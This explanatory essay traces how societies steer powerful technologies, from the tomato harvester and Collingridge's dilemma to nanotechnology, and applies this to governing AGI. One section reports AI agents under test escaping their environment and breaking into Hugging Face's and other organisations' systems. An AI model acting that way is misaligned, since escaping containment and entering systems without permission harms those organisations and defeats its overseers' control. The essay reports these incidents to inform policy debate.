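# Collective control of powerful technologies, and what governing AGI would require

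## How technologies are steered when no one decides for society as a whole

Most powerful technologies have developed without any institution deciding, for society as a whole, whether they should go ahead and in what form. Investors funded some versions and passed over others. Customers bought what suited them, governments funded research for their own purposes, patent offices granted temporary monopolies, courts awarded damages, and regulators checked particular products. Default steering is the direction that all these decisions together give a technology. It can be strong, and it may lead to a result that nobody intended.

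Collective control is a deliberate decision, made on behalf of the people a technology affects, that can stop or redirect the technology. The decision binds those who would profit from ignoring it, and people can revise it later. Whether a society could exercise such control matters now because several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people.

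### The channels of default steering

The mechanical tomato harvester, whose history the political theorist Langdon Winner told in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), is a small, everyday example. Researchers at the University of California, a public institution, developed the machine from the late 1940s on. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. The harvester saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending tax money to benefit a few private interests, and the university replied that their argument would end all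 research with any practical use. Winner knew of no one who alleged a plot. The researchers and the large growers each acted sensibly given their own circumstances, and Californians never made a collective choice about whether so many farms should stop growing tomatoes.

Private investment is probably the most influential channel, since it determines what gets built at scale. Investors can withhold money from a technology, but they go by expected profit, which is a poor guide to social worth. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that innovation is skewed too far towards products with the highest markups. In medicine, cures appear to carry higher markups than prevention. One of his examples is a melanoma drug, approved in 2011, that cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. Investors also have no good way to halt a technology together,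 because those who keep investing gain when others pull out.

Customers can make a product fail by not buying it, but they have much less say over which products are offered. Acemoglu notes that Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, for which good evidence of benefit is lacking. The comparison is rough because antibiotics are cheap and people take them only when ill. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, makes a similar point about software users, who have considerable freedom to choose among the options on a screen but little influence over what those options are.

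Public research money often steers a technology before any investor is interested. Higdon (2026) writes in *The CEO and the Spy*, an opinion article, that Cold War military spending paid for the internet, satellite positioning and touchscreens, which private companies later commercialised. A funder can therefore open up a field and then lose control of its direction once the results pass to industry. Researchers' preferences also affect which technologies get developed. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers prize algorithms that match people at a task, and that this pulls effort towards replacing workers and away from tools that would help them.

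A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, which strengthens the profit motive to invent. Patents are a weak tool for steering technology in any other way, because examiners mainly check whether an invention is new and not obvious, and refusing a patent does not stop anyone from using the invention.

Courts can do more, but only about the dispute in front of them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how a judge refused to admit the result of a polygraph, or lie detector, in a 1922 murder trial, and a federal court held that scientific evidence must come from methods that scientists generally accept. These rulings pushed the polygraph to the margins of criminal justice, but employers kept using it. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that organisations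 outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring. The rulings were about evidence, but suits for damages have much the same limit, and they usually have to wait until someone can show an injury.

Sector regulators can keep a product off the market, but their power is limited. A drug agency judges whether a drug is safe and works, not whether companies should be researching prevention or late-stage cures. Some technologies are also not covered by any regulator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests but does not license, examined nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms and found large demographic disparities in almost all of them. False matches were a hundred times more frequent for images of Black men from West Africa than for those of white men from Eastern Europe. Issues in Science and Technology reports that US police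 forces could keep buying such software with no regulation or oversight of the products.

### Two views of whether this is good enough

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving things to many separate decisions. The knowledge that an economy runs on, he wrote, is scattered among people who know of an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a local shortage. No central board could collect it all, because much of it cannot be captured in statistics. Prices coordinate these people's decisions instead. If tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it, its price rises. Users of tin economise, makers of substitutes produce more, and users of those substitutes adjust in turn, though hardly any of them needs to know why tin became scarce. Hayek concluded that the problem was how to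 "dispense with the need of conscious control", and that people who call for conscious direction have misunderstood it.

The argument is strong when applied to the allocation of resources across an economy, but Hayek was not writing about whether to develop a given technology. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. He also disliked planning by organised industries, which he equated with monopoly and called a halfway house that few people like when they see it. His reasoning favours planning by many competitors and gives less support to leaving decisions to a handful of firms.

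Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, extends the case to technology in Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny*. He was answering Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had said of AI that "we are the decisionmakers" and should use policy to keep it on a beneficial path. Ball replies that no such "we" exists and that humanity has no helmsman. He gives the example of electricity, whose effects nobody could have planned for. Electric lamps left no soot, which made white walls practical. Electricity also let factory owners place machines far from the steam engine, which helped bring about the assembly line and changed the labour market for decades. He thinks the state should act as an umpire among competing ambitions, but he also wants it to build useful things such as technical standards for AI agents.

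Ball's example is good evidence against forecasting a technology's uses in detail. It is weaker evidence against setting limits, since a society can restrict a technology without foreseeing everything about it, though it may then forgo benefits that nobody foresaw.

Winner started from the opposite view, comparing new technologies to acts of legislation because both set a framework for public life that lasts for generations. People have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Afterwards, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, which is the root of what writers on technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. Yet people make these choices with very unequal power and awareness, and mostly without any of the care they would give to a law. Longo and Coeckelbergh's *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (2026) argues that philosophers who took up Winner's question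 have focused too narrowly on single devices and their immediate effects. The case of the harvester partly supports this criticism, because the machine mattered less than the long-standing pattern, which Winner himself stressed, of public agricultural research that favoured large producers.

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Simon Johnson write in *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an extract from their book *Power and Progress*, that better textile machines in eighteenth-century Britain enriched factory owners while workers' incomes failed to rise for almost a hundred years. They attribute the wider sharing of gains in the United States after 1945 to institutions that could stand up to large firms. In an interview, Viswanath's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, they name a secure democracy, strong unions and antitrust enforcement. Unions at that time accepted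 new machines but insisted that employers train workers to run them and pay accordingly.

A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the book's history, objecting that it ignores the effect of welfare benefits on work. The review reports that among able-bodied, working-age people in the poorest fifth by income, excluding full-time students, about two-thirds worked in 1967 and about one-third in 2017. If benefits explain much of that fall, the direction of technology explains less of the change in poor people's incomes.

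The two camps are closer than they look on one point. Acemoglu and Johnson say that government "cannot be the nerve center of innovation", and they want to redirect technology and not to block it. Acemoglu even told Viswanath that its future is "not something we can all democratically vote on." His formal model makes clear what kind of correction he has in mind. People's wellbeing in the model is

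U = ln C + ln E,

where C is consumption and E stands for side effects such as pollution. Scientists choose which of two technologies to work on, and whoever invents a new machine earns the monopoly profit from it. E affects everyone's wellbeing but does not enter that profit, so too much effort goes into technologies with harmful side effects. The number of new machines in a field is proportional to S^(1/(1−δ)), where S is the number of scientists working there and δ is at least 0 and below 1. When δ is 0, twice the scientists produce twice the inventions; when δ is one half, they produce four times as many. Over time this turns into a head start, because past advances in a field make the next ones easier, and an early tilt tends to persist.

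A tax on the side effect would correct the bias without requiring officials to guess which inventions will succeed, which partly answers Hayek's objection. Acemoglu estimated sizeable distortions in automation, health care and energy, though he called the evidence suggestive and some of his inputs rough. But the tax only works if the harm can be measured. Acemoglu left out research fashions and untried alternatives because their harms are hard to measure, and the possible harms of AGI look much more like those than like carbon emissions.

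How well the default system works therefore depends largely on whether it can detect and correct its own mistakes. Hayek's process corrects them through countless small adjustments after something has changed. This works for a commodity like tin, but it works badly when the costs fall on people outside the transaction, and not at all when the damage is permanent. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple instructions that an individual or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks that discovery under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism" will probably produce some eventually. Nielsen presents this as his opinion, without a full argument, and notes that people's intuitions about it vary with their training. If he is wrong, the case for leaving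 technology to existing institutions is much stronger.

### What would count as collective control

Plenty of arrangements look like public control of a technology and turn out to be something less. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who decided, and for whom?
2. Could the decision stop or redirect the technology, or only soften its effects?
3. Did it bind those who would profit from ignoring it?
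4. Could anyone revise it later?

This yardstick is the reference's own, not an established test. Most real cases do well on some questions and badly on others. The American unions' bargains over mechanisation, for instance, bound employers, shaped the jobs that came with the machines, and could be renegotiated. But the unions represented their members, not everyone affected, and they did not try to decide whether mechanisation should happen.

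Winner distinguishes a yes-or-no choice about a technology from later choices about its design, which can matter just as much. When engineers added electronic sorters to the tomato harvester, for example, they changed its effects on wealth and power in California farming. A design decision can therefore count as redirecting a technology, whereas compensating the workers it displaces would only soften its effects.

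Collective control is also different from state control, because a government can act without the public having any real say. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and made whole categories of information secret from the moment they were created. This was very strong control by the second and third questions, because the law effectively shut private companies out of nuclear power and Congress could revise it. In 1954 Congress relaxed several provisions to encourage private companies. But the case fails on the first question, because secrecy kept citizens from judging what officials did under the act, even though an elected legislature had passed it. The FBI and a congressional committee pursued the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had lobbied for civilian control, and smeared several of its members with selective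 leaks. Issues in Science and Technology concludes that the classification system quashed political debate. The secrecy also didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs within a few years.

### AGI, superintelligence and who steers AI now

AGI here means AI able to do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, unless the text gives another definition. Nielsen instead defines it as a system that can rapidly learn to perform at least comparably to an intelligent human being at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most cognitive domains. Nielsen sensibly limits the comparison to tasks where "better" has a definite meaning and people are not already near the best possible performance, which excludes noughts and crosses. American officials now use these terms more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump renamed AI in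 general "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and the government body in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) takes its name from that usage.

At the end of 2026, a few companies, their investors, their chip suppliers and the governments of the United States and China mostly steer AI. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Stanford University figures that Daly cites. Firms competing for capital largely decide how fast to proceed, as Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, so investors have a large indirect say. The firms also need advanced chips and computing capacity, which The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026) counts among the new strategic assets of companies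 and states. In September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), so it does not meet the third question of the yardstick. After a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). iDNES.cz also reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed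 on the need for safety measures, while Trump maintains that nobody can hold the technology back.

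## Acting before a technology is entrenched

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for any attempt at collective control, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission that studied cars in the 1900s thought the most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Few people then could have predicted smog or suburbs where people depend on cars.

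Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he concentrated on preserving the ability to change course. He advised assuming that any decision may turn out to be wrong, and preferring choices whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. He also wanted decisions spread among many people, so that one error would not commit everyone to it. He was wary of technologies that, like nuclear power stations, come in large units, take years to build, tie up a lot of capital and need their own infrastructure.

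This is sensible advice for most technologies, but it assumes that society will survive its mistakes and notice them in time. It also assumes that people can tell when a choice is about to become hard to reverse, which is often difficult.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the steps.

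Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People adopt one or the other in turn and keep what they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience. For someone who naturally prefers B, the payoffs are

A: a + s·n_A

B: b + s·n_B

where b is larger than a, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. This person will choose A anyway if

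n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

The right-hand side is the preference gap divided by the gain per earlier adopter. If the gap is 10 and the gain is 0.5, it equals 20, so once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A. Every newcomer then adds to A's lead, and B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each new adopter, like a running score of coin tosses. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate the odds but could not predict which technology would win. The winner may also be worse in the long run, if the loser would have improved more with the same amount of use.

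Timing matters because the subsidy needed to bring B's natural supporters back to B grows with A's lead. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough when A is 22 ahead, but it has to exceed 40 when A is 100 ahead. There is also less time to act when technologies improve faster. If both groups have a gap of 10 and a gain of 0.5, lock-in takes about 440 adopters on average, according to the standard theory of random walks. If the gain doubles to 1, it takes about 120.

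Lock-in is not inevitable. Arthur notes that competing technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off, as two types of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s. Economists dispute his example of the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop typebars from jamming. Arthur cited reports that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was 35 percent faster than QWERTY. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence was weak and came partly from Dvorak himself.

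The model also leaves out the organisations that grow up around a technology. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called their effect technological momentum. He argued that as a technological system matures, it shapes society more and is shaped by it less, because it acquires factories, trained staff and investors with a stake in keeping it going. One of his cases is the Wilson Dam in Alabama, which the US government began building in 1918 to power munitions plants. The First World War ended long before the dam was finished. Politicians argued for years about what to do with it, and in 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. Hughes thought a mature system could still change direction, but he expected this only when several of its parts came under pressure at once.

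### Assessment, precaution and rules that adapt

Technology assessment is meant to provide the missing information sooner. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of senators and representatives split equally between the two parties. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 reports, which generally set out options and left the choice to Congress. Its 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen job applicants, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The review was useful, but it came about 60 years after the lie detector was invented.

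A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995. Critics complained that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Several European parliaments still have similar offices, and some later programmes involved the public much earlier, most notably for nanotechnology. Assessment has a good record of informing legislators, but it gives nobody the power or the motive to act on the findings.

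The precautionary principle is a guide to acting before the evidence is conclusive. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, contains a fairly modest version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a technology is harmless before anyone may use it.

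Critics mostly attack the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions give no guidance, because bans also create risks, so the principle would forbid them too. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident illustrates the risk of a ban. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the fossil fuels that replaced much of the nuclear power caused roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution.

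There is also plenty of evidence that waiting can cause harm. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency report, recounts this history. Its second volume (2013) examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four that were genuine false alarms. The agency is sympathetic to precaution, and false alarms are hard to count because once regulators restrict something, nobody sees what it would have done. Still, the finding is some evidence that precaution doesn't usually target imaginary dangers.

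A third approach is to set a rule now and schedule its revision. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency first limited fine particles in 1997, at an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and tightened the limit to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit. Scheduled reviews allow evidence to change a rule, but slowly, and they also give each new government a chance to change it for other reasons. Safeguards for gene splicing changed faster. Scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 backed strict early safeguards, which were soon relaxed.

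### The pace of AI and the pace of law

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, a little over three years later. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT while legislators were still working on the act, and the legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's draft.

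AI models change a great deal in that time. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model, a leading one in late 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the task had to be as short as 27 minutes. The measure is uncertain for long tasks because METR had few of them. Newer models have since done considerably better. METR estimated that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow nearly fifty-fold in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force.

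The clearest evidence about the current speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusions. The researchers think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attribute most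 of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The finding covers one company and may hold only for well-specified tasks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers were not confident in this conclusion and changed their minds several times about particular bottlenecks.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably made individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.) A model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the methods used to build it. Since compute did not grow any faster, methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments to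 find better methods, and in her simple model the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays fixed, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated their average productivity gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it offers only limited confirmation. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled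 researchers' output by then, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation relies on very little data. But the problem for legislators is serious even if the speed-up goes no further. At twice the earlier pace, a law that takes 39 months would come after as much progress as used to take six and a half years.

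METR's work also suggests that early ignorance about AI is partly a problem of access. The royal commission on motor cars had no way of finding out about smog, but frontier AI companies already know much of what outsiders don't about their technology. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it does not rule out showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

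The delay can matter even when a company has set itself a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and the public learned of this only in November. Anthropic also wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", while Cotra thinks it already has.

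Regulators can adapt rules only in response to what they can see. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that threshold. But the threshold gives less warning if progress speeds up for reasons other than training compute, as METR found at Anthropic.

AI is acquiring the features that worried Collingridge and Hughes. It depends on very large data centres that take years to plan and build. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that it has released for anyone to download. Investors also have a growing stake in AI. Anthropic went public in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models to help build their successors, but the company adopted a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan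 to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the short period to investor pressure.

### The Hugging Face breach as a warning

If governments cannot foresee harms, they may be able to learn from a small accident before a large one happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the agents had escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic later said that its own models had also got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The OpenAI breach was a fairly good warning because it showed that a company could lose control of its agents during a test, without causing irreversible harm on a large scale.

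Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But as written, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

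In September, two House members announced a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). That month, a Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to order the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

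Enacting a law has been much slower. More than four months after the breach, the Kill Switch bill was still in committee. The September accord remains voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. But the politics may be changing. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

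American drug law suggests that accidents lead to legislation fastest when a bill is already waiting. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people. Congress, which had been working on a new drug law since 1933, passed one the following June that required companies to show their drugs were safe before selling them. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to another drug law in 1962, after Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years investigating the drug industry. Some current AI proposals also predate the breach. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June.

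Accidents also draw more attention to dangers like break-ins, which have a victim and a date, than to dangers like a gradual speed-up in research. Cotra considers the METR report a much more important development than the Hugging Face attack, yet the report's most informative evidence remains unpublished. Congress could look at that evidence without a new law or another accident. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming majority has promised plenty of subpoenas for technology companies.

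## Nanotechnology: early public debate with little power to decide

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Materials can behave differently at that size. Semiconductor particles, for example, glow in different colours depending on their size. Around 2000 the word covered sunscreen ingredients, stain-resistant trousers and parts of computer chips, but also a speculative machine that could copy itself. Several governments paid for public debate about nanotechnology while it was still new, so it is a fair test of whether starting early avoids the Collingridge dilemma.

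### Self-replicating machines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by putting reactive molecules together one by one. He called this molecular manufacturing.

Drexler also explained how it could go wrong. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same. The number of machines then doubles every 1,000 seconds, reaching about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of energy or raw materials first. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

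It reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired magazine. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, but no government adopted the idea.

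Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought that assemblers could not work. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" around the same spot to control a chemical reaction, but that there would be no room for them and atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler debated this in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machines. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler hoped to make, and that nobody knew of a comparable chemistry without water. Neither man had experimental evidence that could settle the dispute.

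### Funders chose materials science

By then, most federal nanotechnology funding had gone to work on materials, electronics and instruments. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US federal research, in 2000. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, report that federal funding rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004.

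The physicist Richard Jones, who worked in the field and advised a British research funder, argues in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011) that nanotechnology was more a political and social project than a new science. Chemists, surface scientists and semiconductor physicists already had research programmes, and the new money gave them a good reason to call their work nanotechnology. In Jones's view, Drexler's book contained little that a laboratory could turn into a research programme.

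The US Congress addressed the more radical possibilities in its *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which ordered a study of whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The Act also told officials to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". But the feasibility study it ordered was about molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. This was much less controversial than Drexler's assemblers. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined Drexler's ideas anyway. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

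Funders passed over assemblers mainly because most chemists thought they would not work, and probably also to avoid associating the field with grey goo. No law banned assemblers or required a licence to work on them, so this was not a case of society governing a dangerous technology. Jones notes that scientists have largely left the details of Drexler's technical work unexamined, so it is not fully settled whether assemblers are feasible.

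Governments also probably would not have held back if assemblers had looked achievable. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which she and Drexler had founded, told a House committee that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament". In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler played down the runaway accident he had made famous. He argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators and that such an accident was unlikely, though someone might still build such replicators on purpose.

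### The call for a moratorium

A more immediate worry was that ordinary nanoparticles might be toxic. In 2002 the ETC Group, a small campaign group based in Canada, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments knew more about their health effects. It repeated the call in a longer report, *The Big Down*, in January 2003. Fisher and Mahajan think that report may have influenced Prince Charles, whose call for caution put grey goo back in the newspapers that April.

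In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their expert group took evidence from scientists, companies and campaigners. It also commissioned two public workshops and a survey of about 1,000 people, of whom 29 percent had heard of nanotechnology. The report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), saw no case for a moratorium and no sign that self-replicating machines were coming. But it did recommend that

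- companies and researchers avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known;
- regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances;
- lists of ingredients say when a product contains them;
- the government pay for a dedicated centre for research on their safety.

The government accepted much of the report but did not fund the centre. In 2007 its own science advisers criticised it for spending only about £3 million in five years on research into the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The proposal on chemicals took until 2020, when the European Union's main chemicals law began to require specific safety data on nanoforms.

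The idea of a moratorium briefly returned in 2006, after a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano went on sale. Dozens of people complained of breathing problems and several went to hospital. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott recount how campaigners demanded an immediate global halt, until the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology. No government ever imposed a general moratorium. The nearest thing to one was a 2008 rule by the Soil Association, a British organic certifier, which barred manufactured nanoparticles from its certified products and so bound only companies that wanted its label.

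### Building the public in

American officials had a commercial reason to consult people early. They had seen public opposition damage the nuclear power and genetically modified crop industries, and feared it would do the same to nanotechnology. Six days after the president signed the 2003 act, Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, said the government should address legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition".

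Langdon Winner, who told the story of the tomato harvester, urged the House science committee in April 2003 to set up panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries. The House included such panels in its bill. According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the Senate reportedly cut them, partly because of a mistaken claim that they had failed elsewhere, and the final act restored some of the language.

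The act calls for "regular and ongoing public discussions" through citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events, "as appropriate". Officials must take the resulting recommendations "into consideration", along with the views of industry, universities and others, but they don't have to follow the recommendations or explain why they did not. The act also requires officials to speed up commercial use and secure American leadership, a combination that Fisher and Mahajan call an unresolved tension. They thought the act could still mark a radical shift because it allowed social concerns to influence research while it was under way.

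The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Less than 1 percent was for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which gives a rough idea of the priorities. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public Participation in Nanotechnology* came out of an official workshop in May 2006, almost two and a half years after the act became law. In 2009 senators introduced *S. 1482*, a bill with a section on public deliberation in decision-making, but Congress did not pass it. The act still contained its original clause on public discussion at the end of 2022.

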